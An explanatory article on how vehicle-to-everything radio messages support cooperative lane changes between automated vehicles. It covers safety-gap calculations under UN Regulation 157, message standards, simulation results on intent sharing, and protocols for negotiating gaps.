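# Vehicle-to-everything communication in cooperative lane changes: what it adds to safety and where its benefits are disputed

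## What makes a lane change hard and what radio messages can add

Vehicle-to-everything communication, or V2X, is the exchange of data by radio between a vehicle and other vehicles, roadside equipment, or a network. Research on it goes back to the late 1990s. It was first used to warn human drivers, and more recently to help automated vehicles change lanes. In a cooperative lane change, V2X messages affect the decision or motion of at least one vehicle. A connected automated vehicle sends and receives these messages, while a sensor-only automated vehicle relies only on its own cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance).

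Few cars have the radios so far. In *6G-Enabled Cooperative Connected and Automated Mobility*, Boban, Bazzi and colleagues (2026) found limited deployments in several markets but none on a massive scale, which helps explain why so much of the research relies on simulated traffic.

### The steps of a lane change

An automated lane change starts with a reason, such as a slow truck ahead, a blocked lane or an approaching exit. The software then looks for a gap in the target lane and checks whether it will stay open and whether the vehicles around it will have room to react. The car moves over only after these checks. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane without constant supervision by the driver, follows much the same order. It requires a reason, free space that exists or will shortly appear, and an assessment of the target lane. The sideways movement should be one continuous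 motion, and the car may steer back into its old lane if the situation changes halfway.

Engineers often divide the work of changing lanes into two levels. In *FORESEE*, Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2026) describe a strategy level, which determines when to change lanes, and a control level, which turns that decision into steering, throttle and braking. Most of the cooperative designs they reviewed use V2X at the control level.

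The four vehicles that matter most in a lane change are the leader and follower in the current lane and the leader and follower in the target lane. The car changing lanes, which researchers call the host vehicle, must not run into its own leader while it waits or speeds up to reach a gap. The gap lies between the target-lane leader and the target-lane follower. The follower is usually the more difficult of the two because the host will move in front of it. It is also the vehicle most likely to receive a request to make room, which makes it the remote vehicle. The follower in the current lane generally gains space when the host leaves, but it has to slow down if the host brakes to fit into a gap. On a three-lane road, a fifth vehicle may also matter if it is heading for the same gap from the far lane.

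### Time to collision

Time to collision is a common measure of how close two vehicles are to colliding. It is the gap between them divided by their closing speed, assuming neither changes speed. If the follower in the target lane is 40 m behind the host and 8 m/s faster, the time to collision is 40 ÷ 8 = 5 seconds.

The follower needs to brake only mildly. To match the host's speed with 10 m left, it has 30 m in which to lose 8 m/s. The required deceleration is the square of the closing speed divided by twice the distance, or 64 ÷ 60, about 1.1 m/s². This is below the 2 m/s² that Molina-Masegosa and colleagues set as comfortable braking in their traffic simulations.

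The calculation assumes that the follower brakes at once. If it takes 1.4 seconds to start braking, it closes another 11 m first and then has to brake at about 1.7 m/s². A gap of 10 m is also very small at motorway speed. Regulation 157 sets a stricter test, under which the host should aim not to make an approaching vehicle brake at all. If braking is unavoidable, the follower must not have to brake harder than 3 m/s², and the gap must never fall below the distance the host travels in one second. The test counts the follower's braking from 0.4 seconds after the maneuver starts if the host's sensors have already had the follower in full view for a second during the sideways movement, and from 1.4 seconds otherwise. UN Regulation 171, on driver assistance systems, has the same limits in the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, and normally requires the car to signal for at least 3 seconds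 before it moves.

At 108 km/h the host covers 30 m in a second. The follower in the example would then have only 10 m to slow by 8 m/s. That requires a deceleration of 3.2 m/s² even with instant braking, so the lane change fails the test. The same gap and the same 5 seconds would pass the test if the host were travelling below about 94 km/h and the delay were the shorter one.

Time to collision is useful as a first measure but poor as a final one, because it leaves out reaction time and the space that remains afterwards. It also has no finite value when two cars travel at equal speed, even if they are almost touching. For that case, Regulation 157 separately requires a follower that is no faster than the host to be behind it by at least the distance the follower travels in one second.

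### What onboard sensors cannot supply

All of these calculations need the follower's position and speed, which a vehicle relying only on its own sensors may not have. Cameras and lidar need a clear line of sight, and large vehicles obstruct radar as well. A truck in the target lane can hide a motorcycle behind it. Boban and colleagues reproduce simulation results that compare a forward-facing sensor, an all-round sensor and a set modeled on Tesla's Autopilot. None of the three detected every object around the car on its own, and obstruction reduced detection most in dense traffic. Once vehicles shared their detections by radio, all three setups detected 100% of objects out to 250 m.

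Limited sensor range can also prevent a lane change, even when nothing blocks the sensors' view. When the sensors detect nothing behind, Regulation 157 requires the software to assume that a vehicle is at the edge of their rearward range, traveling 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. If the host car is stuck behind a truck at 90 km/h on a motorway with a limit of 130 km/h, the assumed vehicle approaches at 160 km/h, which is 19.4 m/s faster. Under the test above with the shorter delay, the rear sensors must then reach about 96 m. A car whose sensors reach 80 m has to stay behind the truck at that speed, even if the next lane is clear for a kilometer. Under Regulation 171, the assumed vehicle goes no faster than the speed limit or 130 km/h, whichever is lower, so about 50 m is enough. An amendment described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the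 01 series of amendments* (2025) further restricted regular lane changes under Regulation 157 to roads where the system can assess and handle an approaching vehicle's speed.

A message from an approaching car could let a car changing lanes plan around a real vehicle with a known speed, instead of an assumed one. The lack of a message is less informative, because cars without radios don't send any.

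A vehicle's limited sensing range ahead causes delays more than it reduces safety. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues give the example of a car that changes lanes to accelerate and then finds a slower vehicle further up the new lane. They also simulated a motorway with a stationary obstacle in the right-hand lane. Vehicles using only local information began to look for a gap when they reached the obstacle or the queue behind it, and by then suitable gaps were scarce. More vehicles got stuck as traffic became denser.

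Sensors measure where another vehicle is and how it is moving, but software has to predict what its driver will do next. Regulation 157 lists the other car's indicator, its motion and the traffic around it as signs of whether it is about to enter the same gap. Human drivers use the same clues, which fail in the same way when someone forgets to signal. Maksimovski, Festag and Facchi (2021) point out in *A Survey on Decentralized Cooperative Maneuver Coordination for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that exchanging driving intentions gives planning software direct information in place of a prediction. This works best when a computer is also driving the other car, because its planned path already exists as data, unlike a human driver's plan.

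### The radios

Vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) communication carries messages between vehicles, and vehicle-to-infrastructure (V2I) communication carries them between a vehicle and a roadside unit, which is fixed V2X equipment beside the road. Both can help with a lane change. SAE, an engineering society that writes standards for the car industry, gives a V2I example in *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024), where roadside equipment directs automated vehicles as they merge.

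Nearby vehicles can communicate directly by radio using one of two incompatible families of technology. The older one derives from Wi-Fi and is called DSRC (dedicated short-range communications) in the United States and ITS-G5 in Europe. *Communication Technologies for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) recounts that work on it began after the US communications regulator set aside spectrum near 5.9 GHz in 1999. The underlying standard, IEEE 802.11p, followed in 2010. The newer family, cellular V2X or C-V2X, comes from the body that standardizes mobile phone networks and has a 4G version, LTE-V2X, and a 5G version, NR-V2X. Despite its name, C-V2X also lets vehicles communicate directly with no base station nearby.

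A Wi-Fi-based radio listens to the channel and transmits when it is quiet. Vehicles using the 5G version outside a base station's control also listen first, but can then reserve slots at regular intervals for their next several messages. Wi-Fi-based and cellular radios cannot decode each other's signals, so two cars with different types cannot exchange messages. The two types can also interfere with each other. The European carmakers' association, quoted in the trade magazine ITS International, warned that this happens when ITS-G5 and the 4G version use the same channel. ETSI (2020), the European telecommunications standards body, expected several technologies to operate in the 5.9 GHz band at once.

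Regions are choosing different radio technologies. Carmakers have sold more than 2 million vehicles with ITS-G5 in Europe, according to *The Role of Collective Perception and 5G NR-V2X Sidelink in Road Safety* (Todisco, Andreani and colleagues, 2026). China and the United States are choosing C-V2X alone, though it is somewhat uncertain whether they will use the 4G or the 5G version.

A vehicle can also send its data through the mobile network, via a base station. This reaches much further than direct radio but requires coverage and adds delay. Häfner, Bajpai and colleagues (2021) note in *A Survey on Cooperative Architectures and Maneuvers for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that production cars already receive warnings of hazards and traffic jams this way. The original 3G networks, however, were too slow for V2V safety uses.

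Three measures describe how well V2X communication works. Latency is the time from when one vehicle sends a message to when the application in the other vehicle receives it. The packet delivery ratio is the share of sent messages that a given receiver gets. The penetration rate is the share of vehicles in traffic that have compatible V2X equipment.

Häfner and colleagues cite a standard V2V latency requirement of less than 100 milliseconds, and less than 20 in certain cases. In the worked example, the gap shrinks by 0.8 m in 100 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 3 to 11 m the follower covers before it starts to brake. A single delay of this size therefore matters little here, but several lost messages in a row can matter more.

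### Three degrees of cooperation

Vehicles can cooperate by knowing where others are, by knowing what they intend, or by agreeing on who does what. The scheme most researchers use, from SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), calls these status sharing, intent sharing, and agreement seeking. *Cooperative Driving Automation Transportation Systems Management and Operations Strategies and Use Cases*, from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), compares them to a brake light, a turn signal, and the hand signals drivers exchange at a merge. In SAE's fourth class, prescriptive cooperation, a vehicle follows an instruction, as in the roadside-directed merge above.

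In the earlier example, the host is travelling at 108 km/h and the follower is 40 m behind and 8 m/s faster. If the follower broadcasts its position and speed, the host has the numbers it needs even when a truck hides the follower, but it still has to guess what the follower will do next. If the follower also broadcasts its planned path, the host may learn that it is about to take an exit, in which case the gap will open by itself, or that it is about to accelerate. The host can then decide whether to take the gap, but the follower has not committed to anything.

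With an agreement, the follower slows down first. Braking at 2 m/s², it loses the 8 m/s speed difference while the gap shrinks by 16 m to 24 m, and it then drops back another 6 m to restore the one-second distance. The host crosses only after that, so if the plan fails, it is still in its own lane. A lane change in which another vehicle agrees by message to make room is called a negotiated lane change.

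The boundaries are less clear in practice. A vehicle can broadcast its preferred path so that others might adapt, and *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* (2023) counts this as agreement seeking even though no one replies explicitly. Terms also vary between papers. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues call negotiated lane changes "coordinated" and keep "cooperative" for decisions informed by V2X, whereas Häfner and colleagues reserve "cooperative maneuvers" for cases in which vehicles agree on joint actions.

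Agreement also requires a more automated vehicle. In SAE's scheme, it does not apply to cars with only driver assistance, where a person can override the system at any moment. Most deployments today are at the first degree, and Todisco and colleagues expect sharing sensor data to become widespread before sharing plans does.

### Fewer collisions and smoother traffic

SAE gives cooperative driving two main aims, safety and traffic flow, which call for different evidence. A cautious car that relies only on its own sensors and refuses every doubtful gap causes few collisions, but it gets stuck behind trucks and misses exits. V2X would let it complete more lane changes but would hardly change its crash record. A message prevents a collision only if it reaches a car that would otherwise have made an unsafe lane change, for instance because of a hidden motorcycle or a second car entering the same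 gap.

The intersection algorithms in FHWA's overview treat safety as a set of hard constraints and maximize throughput within them, so better information should mainly shorten delays. Similarly, SAE states that nothing in its taxonomy should suggest that automated driving needs cooperation to be safe.

The two aims can also conflict. A car that has received the follower's plan to brake can accept a gap it would otherwise refuse, which improves traffic flow. But if the follower changes its plan and the update does not arrive, the car will already be crossing into a gap it would have refused on sensor data alone.

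## What the messages contain and why sharing intentions matters

A car can plan around another car's intentions only if it receives them in a message, and most V2X messages don't include them. Status messages describe the sender's current state. Sensor-sharing messages describe the objects the sender detects around it. Maneuver messages, the newest type, contain the path the sender plans to drive.

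### Status messages

The European status message is the Cooperative Awareness Message (CAM), and the American one is the Basic Safety Message (BSM). Every CAM from a vehicle carries a station number, the type of vehicle, its position, a time stamp and fast-changing data such as speed and heading. The vehicle adds slower-changing data, such as the state of its exterior lights, no more than once every half second. The current specification, from ETSI (2026), also has optional fields for the vehicle's lane, the positions of its brake and accelerator pedals, and its predicted path.

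A car sends between one and ten of these messages a second. A new one is due when the car has moved more than 4 m, changed speed by more than 0.5 m/s or turned by more than 4 degrees since the last one. The follower in the earlier example, at 38 m/s, covers 4 m in about a tenth of a second, so it can send at close to the maximum rate unless the channel is busy, when the interval can be as long as a second.

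Without the optional path, the host has to predict the follower's next move, because speed and heading only change once the follower has begun to act. The turn indicator gives some warning, but it is sent less often, with the slower-changing data, so the host may receive it half a second late.

### Sensor-sharing messages

ETSI's *Collective Perception Service* (2023) specifies the European sensor-sharing message, the Collective Perception Message (CPM). Its American counterpart is the Sensor Data Sharing Message (SDSM). ETSI's data dictionary defines an entry for each detected object that gives its motion and orientation at a stated time. CPMs are sent between one and ten times a second.

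Such a message can alert a host vehicle to a motorcycle that has no radio, which is useful while few vehicles have radios. However, the host has to rely on another car's sensors, and a motorcycle missing from the message may have been out of that car's view. If two cars report the same motorcycle in slightly different places, the host's software also has to determine whether there are one or two motorcycles.

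The sender knows no more about the motorcyclist's intentions than the host would with a clear view. Mizutani, Tsukada and Esaki (2021), in *AutoMCM*, point out that status and sensor-sharing messages were not designed for planning paths together, which requires future positions. According to ETSI's *Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS); Pre-standardization study* (2024), uncertainty about others' intentions usually makes road users drive more slowly and wait for larger gaps.

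### Maneuver messages

The maneuver message is called MCM in Europe and MSCM in the United States. In the format that ETSI's study proposes, the message starts with the time and the sender's position and heading. It then gives either the sender's own possible paths or advice for other vehicles. Roadside units and special vehicles, such as police cars, send the advice.

An ordinary car sends between one and 16 paths, and the first is always the one it currently plans to drive. Each path has an identification number and a series of future positions reaching about 30 seconds ahead. The message can also indicate whether a computer controls the car's speed, steering or both.

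Each path also has a cost between −1 and 1. A cost of −1 marks the path the car would drive if all other equipped vehicles gave way to it, and a cost of 1 marks the path on which it would do the most to help another vehicle. Each manufacturer would calculate its own costs, so two cars could give the same path different values. The costs are only a rough guide to how much help a car is requesting or offering.

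The simplest way to describe a path is as a list of points with times. The preferred format in ETSI's study describes the path relative to the lanes, with one formula for the distance along the lane at each moment and another for the sideways offset. This makes a lane change explicit in the message and reduces the effect of small errors in the sender's absolute position. However, the receiver needs a map and has to match the sender's lanes to its own.

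SAE's format gives the host more ways to describe the space it wants: as a path, as a box at a fixed position, or as a box defined by one or two surrounding vehicles. The last option suits a lane change well because the gap moves with the traffic.

In ETSI's study, cars broadcast their planned paths periodically, which keeps other cars informed but takes up radio capacity. Mizutani and colleagues chose to send paths only when a car needs to coordinate, but they still had to drop four out of every five points to fit a path into a single radio frame.

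A planned path can change after the car has sent it, and a human driver may not follow it, which is one reason to include the state of automation in the message. An error in the sender's position can also make the whole path appear to be in the wrong lane.

### How a desired path becomes a request

ETSI's study distinguishes a car's planned path from its desired path. The planned path, which ETSI calls the reference trajectory, should be free of conflicts with other vehicles. The desired path, or requested trajectory, is one the car can't take because a vehicle with priority is in the way.

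In the earlier example, the host is travelling at 30 m/s and the follower is 40 m behind it in the next lane at 38 m/s. The host's planned path keeps it in its own lane, and its desired path takes it into the next lane in 3 seconds. By then the gap will have shrunk to 16 m, and 2 seconds later it will be zero. The host's desired path therefore overlaps the follower's planned path.

The host requests room to change lanes by broadcasting its desired path alongside its planned one. The follower's software also detects that the host's desired path overlaps the follower's planned path. It looks for a slower path that would leave room and calculates how much of a disadvantage taking it would be. If the disadvantage is small enough, the follower broadcasts the slower path as its new plan. The host can then adopt its desired path as its planned path.

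Traffic law determines which vehicle has to make the request. The vehicles also need a shared definition of a conflict, which ETSI's study leaves partly to each vehicle. In its example, a car joining a motorway accepts a time to collision of less than 1 second, while the car already there requires a longer one. The joining car therefore detects no conflict and has no reason to adapt. If a conflict persists, every vehicle involved has to fall back on a safe response, typically slowing down, regardless of which has priority.

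Mizutani and colleagues reverse part of this procedure. Their host vehicle first collects the planned paths of the cars around it and checks whether any will come too close to its own. It then sends the conflicting car a slower version of that car's path, which the car can accept or refuse. In ETSI's basic design, the follower itself works out how to make room.

### Which standards are final

SAE's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (J3186), the American standard for maneuver messages, defines the messages and the rules for exchanging them between vehicles. SAE published the final standard in March 2023, and this first edition is still current.

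Europe has no final equivalent. ETSI's April 2024 study, TR 103 578, is a technical report that collects proposals and sets no binding format. In *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios*, Leiva Ricart and Domingo Mateu (2026) still described the planned binding specification, TS 103 561, as ongoing in January 2026. They had nevertheless put its messages into a prototype car, which successfully negotiated lane changes with another vehicle on a proving ground.

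The standard for the newer European status message is final, and ETSI published its latest version, TS 103 900 V2.3.1, in May 2026. A car may include its predicted path about once a second, or sooner if the last one has become significantly and perhaps dangerously wrong. The path can have up to 16 points, according to ETSI's data dictionary. Older receivers can read the rest of the message without understanding the path.

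European cars can therefore share a future path under a finished standard, but there is no finished standard yet for asking for room. It is also somewhat unclear how far a predicted path counts as a plan. ETSI's 2024 study described the two definitions as easy to confuse and called for clarification.

### How much sharing plans helped in simulation

Intent sharing is optional in both the American standard and the European status message. *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2025) tested how much intent sharing adds to negotiated lane changes.

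The simulation covered 5 km of motorway with three lanes in each direction. Cars made up 80% of the traffic and trucks 20%, with average desired speeds of 120 and 80 km/h. The simulation ran at densities of 15 and 25 vehicles per kilometer per lane, first on a clear road and then with a stationary vehicle blocking the right-hand lane.

A host vehicle asked for room only when it predicted that a lane change within the next 5 seconds would benefit it but that a vehicle in the next lane was in the way. The lane change also had to become possible if that vehicle braked at 2 m/s² for one second and then held its speed. Both conditions depend on predicting the traffic correctly.

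In the baseline, the host assumed that the nearest vehicles would keep their current speeds. With intent sharing, it received the future paths of the vehicles immediately behind it and of all vehicles up to 500 m ahead. An attempt counted as a failure if the host aborted it because of unexpected traffic or took over 3 seconds longer than first estimated.

| Road | Vehicles per km per lane | Successful attempts | Successes per vehicle per hour | Failures per vehicle per hour |
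|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 15 | 57% → 85% | 4.1 → 4.4 | 3.1 → 0.7 |
| Clear | 25 | 41% → 79% | 5.1 → 6.2 | 5.2 → 1.6 |
| Blocked lane | 15 | 55% → 85% | 4.4 → 5.3 | 3.6 → 1.0 |
| Blocked lane | 25 | 47% → 79% | 4.5 → 6.0 | 5.0 → 1.6 |

*Each pair gives the baseline first and intent sharing second.*

The success rate improved more than the number of completed lane changes did. On the clear road at the lower density, the success rate rose from 57% to 85%, but the number of successful negotiated lane changes rose by only about 7%. At the higher density, that number rose by about 22%. Most of the improvement in the success rate came from hosts no longer starting attempts that would fail. This is still useful because each failed attempt can make another vehicle brake unnecessarily.

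Intent sharing also improved timing. Most of the successful host vehicles changed lanes very close to the planned moment, while those in the baseline were more often early or late.

The design of the comparison favors intent sharing. The baseline assumed that vehicles would hold a constant speed, which is about the simplest prediction possible. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues got similar results when they assumed constant acceleration, but they did not test a predictor trained on traffic data, which might have closed part of the gap. The baseline also considered only the nearest vehicles. Some of the gain may therefore come from having information about traffic up to 500 m ahead, which status and sensor-sharing messages could partly provide without vehicles sharing their plans.

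The paths in the intent-sharing case were also unusually accurate. The researchers calculated them with the same driving model that moved the vehicles in the simulation, except near the 500 m limit, where they assumed constant speed. The simulation did not include the errors that arise when a real planner changes its plan, misjudges its position or reacts to events its model did not predict. The host also had the path of every vehicle in that stretch, as if all of them were broadcasting, and lost intent messages apparently did not affect its predictions.

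Even so, 15% to 21% of attempts failed, mainly because of events more than 500 m ahead. The results are probably close to the most that intent sharing could add to this kind of lane change. The study measured completed maneuvers but not collisions.

### Intent messages on real roads

*Evaluating Intent Sharing Communication using Real Connected Vehicles*, by Wang, Avedisov and colleagues, examines whether plans reach other cars reliably, using tests on two Michigan highways in 2023. One car was parked to receive messages, first at a rest area beside rural US-23 and then at the roadside of urban I-275. Another car drove along the highway and sent ten status messages and ten intent messages a second. Both cars had human drivers and commercially available radios.

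The researchers wrote the same intentions in two ways. The compact version gave a lane and upper and lower limits on speed and acceleration for the next few seconds, and took up 51 bytes. The longer version listed the stretches of road the car would occupy at a series of moments up to 10 seconds ahead. It took up 431 to 1,231 bytes, depending on how closely spaced the moments were.

The compact message had the best packet delivery ratio on both roads at distances up to 1 km, and the ratio for longer messages fell more sharply as the cars moved apart. All message sizes did worse on the urban highway, where there was more traffic and more buildings in the way. A detailed plan is therefore less likely to arrive than a rough one, particularly from far ahead, so the simulation's assumption of perfect knowledge over 500 m looks optimistic.

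Wang and colleagues then simulated a merge to find out how much the losses matter. A car waits at the end of a ramp while another approaches on the main road at 13.4 m/s, starting 120 m before the merge zone. The waiting car has to decide whether it can pull out ahead without both cars occupying the same 20 m of road at once.

With status messages alone, the waiting car has to allow for anything the approaching car could physically do. If the approaching car can accelerate at 3 m/s², after 4 seconds it could be 24 m further along than its current speed suggests. If an intent message shows that it will speed up by at most 0.44 m/s, that extra distance falls to less than 2 m. The waiting car can therefore still pull out safely when the approaching car is closer.

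The researchers ran the simulation 500 times for each delivery ratio. The benefit was almost the same at 40% as at 100%, but fell steeply at lower ratios. One message covers the next 10 seconds. At ten messages a second and 40% delivery, the chance of missing all ten in a given second is about 0.6%.

Both that calculation and the simulation assume that each message loss is independent of the previous one. On a real road, a truck between the two cars can block many messages in a row. The approaching car was also on cruise control, so its intentions never changed and old messages remained accurate. If its driver had decided to speed up while messages were being lost, the waiting car could have pulled out based on an outdated plan.

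## How two vehicles agree on a gap

In a negotiated lane change, a broadcast plan becomes a commitment between two cars. They must then keep track of the same agreement over a radio link that sometimes loses messages, while the traffic around them keeps moving.

*Towards effective V2X maneuver coordinations* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2024) sets out a reference design for such an agreement. The design is a state machine, which lists the states a vehicle can be in, the messages it sends in each state and the events that move it to another. It follows the general framework of SAE's J3186 standard and fills in details that the standard leaves open.

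### From request to lane change

Every vehicle starts in the intent-sharing state, in which it broadcasts its planned path for the next 5 seconds. It sends a new message when the plan changes significantly or when a second has passed since the last message. Messages are at least 100 milliseconds apart.

When another vehicle blocks a lane change, the vehicle trying to change lanes becomes the host and starts a negotiation. It sends a request every 100 milliseconds. The request identifies the host, the other (remote) vehicle and the maneuver, and gives the negotiation's start time and the host's expected finish time so that both vehicles can work to the same deadlines.

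The remote vehicle declines by sending its next ordinary intent message within 100 milliseconds, which the host treats as a refusal. It accepts by sending a response every 100 milliseconds until it receives a reply. The host then sends a confirmation and repeats it for as long as the maneuver lasts. The remote vehicle starts to brake only when a confirmation arrives. Without the confirmation, it might slow down for a host that never received its acceptance.

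The negotiation must end within 1 second of its start. The lane change must be expected to finish within 5 seconds of that start, because the planned paths reach no further. The design adds 3 seconds in case traffic doesn't develop quite as expected, so the whole attempt can last up to 8 seconds. Once the host has changed lanes, it returns to intent sharing, and its next intent message releases the remote vehicle to speed up again.

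SAE's service also allows agreements among more than two vehicles. As *V2X Misbehavior in Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Service* (2022) describes it, the maneuver starts only if every participant agrees, and a single refusal ends the negotiation. Any participant can cancel later, for instance because of a flat tire. The maneuver is complete when each vehicle has acknowledged finishing its part. The 2024 design involves only one host and one remote vehicle.

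### How much room the braking makes

In this team's simulations, the remote vehicle brakes at 2 m/s² for 1 second and then holds its new speed. During that second it falls 1 m behind where it would otherwise have been. It is then 2 m/s slower, so it falls back another 2 m every second. Five seconds after it started braking, it has opened 1 + 4 × 2 = 9 m. In general, it has opened 2*t* − 1 meters after *t* seconds, for *t* ≥ 1.

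The negotiation uses some of this time. If the cars agree within 0.2 seconds, the remote vehicle has 4.8 seconds left before the latest planned finish and opens 8.6 m. If they need the full second, it opens only 7 m. A host that waits out the 3-second margin gains another 6 m.

Whether 9 m is enough depends mainly on the difference in speed. Suppose the host and the follower in the target lane are both at 30 m/s, with the follower 20 m back. Five seconds after the follower starts braking, it is travelling at 28 m/s and is 29 m back. When the follower is no faster than the host, Regulation 157 requires a gap of at least the distance the follower covers in one second, which here is 28 m. At these speeds, the smallest starting gap that would work is 19 m.

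The simulated cars need less space. *On the Impact of V2X-based Maneuver Coordination on the Traffic* (Correa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2021) describes the simulator, which sets a car's basic following distance at 2 m plus the distance it travels in 0.8 seconds. At 28 m/s this is about 24 m, so a starting gap of just over 15 m would be enough.

The one second of braking reduces the speed difference by only 2 m/s, or about 7 km/h, so any follower that was more than 2 m/s faster than the host keeps closing in. This is far too little for the example in the earlier sections, where the follower is 40 m behind the host and 8 m/s faster. After 5 seconds, when it would have drawn level without braking, the follower is 9 m behind and still 6 m/s faster, which gives a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. It would have to brake for 4 seconds to match the host's speed.

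A host vehicle sends a request only if the standard braking would open enough room. In this example it would not, so the host would send nothing and wait. The method suits traffic in which the two lanes move at similar speeds but the gaps are a little too short.

If the first car in the target lane can't help, a host can ask the second. Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations*. Between 20% and 30% of the negotiations that hosts started were with the second car, and the success rate stayed about the same. Letting hosts ask a third car added almost nothing, since it accounted for only about 0.5% of negotiations on a clear road and about 1% when a stationary obstacle blocked a lane.

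Distance explains this, because the gap opens behind the first car and the host can use it only after that car has passed. A car 15 m behind the host and 8 m/s faster passes it in about 3 seconds. From 40 m behind, passing takes more than 5 seconds, which is longer than the planned path lasts.

### Why most attempts fail in dense traffic

Molina-Masegosa and colleagues tested the 2024 design on the same simulated motorway and with the same mix of cars and trucks as in their later study of intent sharing. The table gives each outcome as a percentage of all attempts.

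| Outcome | 10 vehicles per km per lane | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host changed lanes as agreed | 62 | 55 | 43 | 27 |
| Remote vehicle was busy with another maneuver | 9 | 8 | 14 | 25 |
| Vehicles agreed, but time ran out | 26 | 33 | 38 | 43 |
| Vehicles agreed, but host moved to a different lane | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Messages were lost | <0.1 | <0.1 | <0.1 | <0.1 |

As density rose from 10 to 25 vehicles per kilometer per lane, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 62% to 27%, and the share that failed after the vehicles had agreed rose from 28% to 48%. Lost messages caused fewer than one attempt in a thousand to fail, partly because the cars were close together, they repeated every message, and the simulated channel was not crowded. A later section covers crowded channels.

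An agreed gap can still fail because the agreement covers only two vehicles, while a lane change depends on at least four. If the leader in the target lane brakes, the gap closes from the front, however carefully the follower keeps its distance. A car from the far lane may move into the new space. The host may also no longer need to change lanes, for example when the truck ahead of it speeds up. Denser traffic brings more lane changes and more braking, and the gap may have to stay open through them for several seconds.

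Busy partners become more common because more neighboring vehicles try to negotiate at the same time. The design also exaggerated this effect by letting a host send another request to the same busy vehicle immediately after a refusal and counting each repeat as another failed attempt.

Counting only the attempts that led to an agreement gives a fairer measure of how well agreements hold. Of these, 69% succeeded at the lowest traffic density and 36% at the highest, so the change in density alone cut the success rate by almost half. In the team's later study, intent sharing nearly doubled the success rate at the highest density, so much of the problem lies in poor prediction before the request.

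In that later study, Molina-Masegosa and colleagues nearly eliminated busy partners by forbidding a new negotiation within 500 m of an active one. On a 5 km road, this allows at most ten negotiations at a time in each direction, among 375 vehicles at a density of 25 vehicles per kilometer per lane. Some hosts that could have changed lanes with help therefore have to wait.

The simulations also made agreement easier by having a remote vehicle refuse only if it was already busy. A real vehicle might refuse because slowing down would delay its passengers too much.

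When an attempt fails, the host normally stays in its lane, so the failure isn't a near miss. The main drawback is that another vehicle has braked unnecessarily, which disrupts traffic more as density rises. In their 2021 simulations, Correa and colleagues found that the braking caused no overall loss of speed at 30 vehicles per kilometer per lane, but at 40 it slowed some vehicles that were already travelling below 60 km/h. Successful lane changes also contribute to the slowdown, because each one starts with a car braking in the target lane.

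### When the two cars fall out of step

Each car's record of the other's state comes only from the last message it received, so one car may still treat an agreement as active after the other has left it. This can happen at the end of a successful lane change, when the host returns to intent sharing and its next message may not be due for up to a second. Until that message arrives, the remote vehicle keeps its lower speed and rejects other requests. Each extra second adds 2 m to the unneeded gap, and a lost message prolongs the wait.

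A worse mismatch can arise at the start if the host receives the acceptance and begins the maneuver, but none of its confirmations gets through. When the 1-second limit expires, the remote vehicle gives up without having braked. The host keeps waiting for a gap until it receives an ordinary intent message from the remote vehicle or runs out of time. This did not happen in the simulations, where message losses were rare. The reverse happened in very few attempts. Traffic shifted, the host changed lanes without help during the negotiation, and the remote vehicle was left waiting for a confirmation.

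Molina-Masegosa and colleagues proposed several remedies. While making room, the remote vehicle would send a status message every 100 milliseconds instead of its less frequent intent messages. Each car would treat any other type of message from its partner as a sign that the partner has withdrawn. A car that receives a message about the maneuver would also have to send its next message within 100 milliseconds, even if that is only an ordinary intent message. Each car would then usually detect its partner's withdrawal within about a tenth of a second instead of a full second.

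The status and confirmation messages would also include the deadline for the maneuver. Other cars could wait until then before sending a request, which would reduce repeated requests to busy vehicles.

In other designs, cars announce the end of an agreement. In the protocol by Mizutani and colleagues, the car that started the negotiation sends one type of message when the maneuver is finished and another to abandon it. Other cars then don't have to infer the end from a change of message type, but these messages can also get lost. *On the Coexistence of Maneuver Coordination Service with Use-Case Specific Applications* (2023) proposes a keep-alive function for cars that otherwise send maneuver messages only on demand. In a test of highway merging, combining keep-alive with on-demand messages used the radio channel more efficiently and raised the rate of successful merges.

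Privacy rules can also cause a mismatch. To make cars harder to track, European rules limit how long a V2X radio can use the same station number. If the number changes during a lane change, the other car may no longer recognize the sender. ETSI's 2024 study suggests that cars could signal that they need to keep their numbers until the maneuver is over.

### Ending a hopeless agreement early

In the 2024 design, two cars could remain committed to a lane change that had become impossible until the time limit. Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2026) added a cancellation message in *When Cooperation Should End*. A host that no longer has a reason to change lanes sends this message every 100 milliseconds until the remote vehicle answers with an ordinary intent message. The remote vehicle abandons the planned slowdown as soon as the cancellation arrives, and the host carries on as planned.

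On average, cancellation halved the time vehicles spent in failed attempts. At medium and high densities, hosts started 20% to 30% more negotiations because more vehicles were free. Successful lane changes rose by only 5% to 7% at densities between 20 and 35 vehicles per kilometer per lane.

Most of the extra negotiations therefore failed as well. Cancelled attempts alone outnumbered all the failures in the simulations without cancellation. Each cancelled attempt ended sooner, but more drivers were involved in a request that failed. Since the remote vehicle does all its braking in the first second, a cancellation after that point only shortens its time at reduced speed.

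The rule for cancelling is also crude. It depends only on whether the host still has a reason to change lanes, and in unsettled traffic that reason can disappear and return within moments, so some cancelled attempts might have succeeded a second or two later. Cancelling less readily would save more of these attempts, but would also prolong more of those that had no chance of succeeding.

### Coordination without an explicit answer

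Vehicles that exchange planned and desired paths, as described earlier, can coordinate without sending requests and responses to a named partner. Researchers call this implicit coordination. The host vehicle treats a change in the other vehicle's path as consent and an unchanged path as a refusal.

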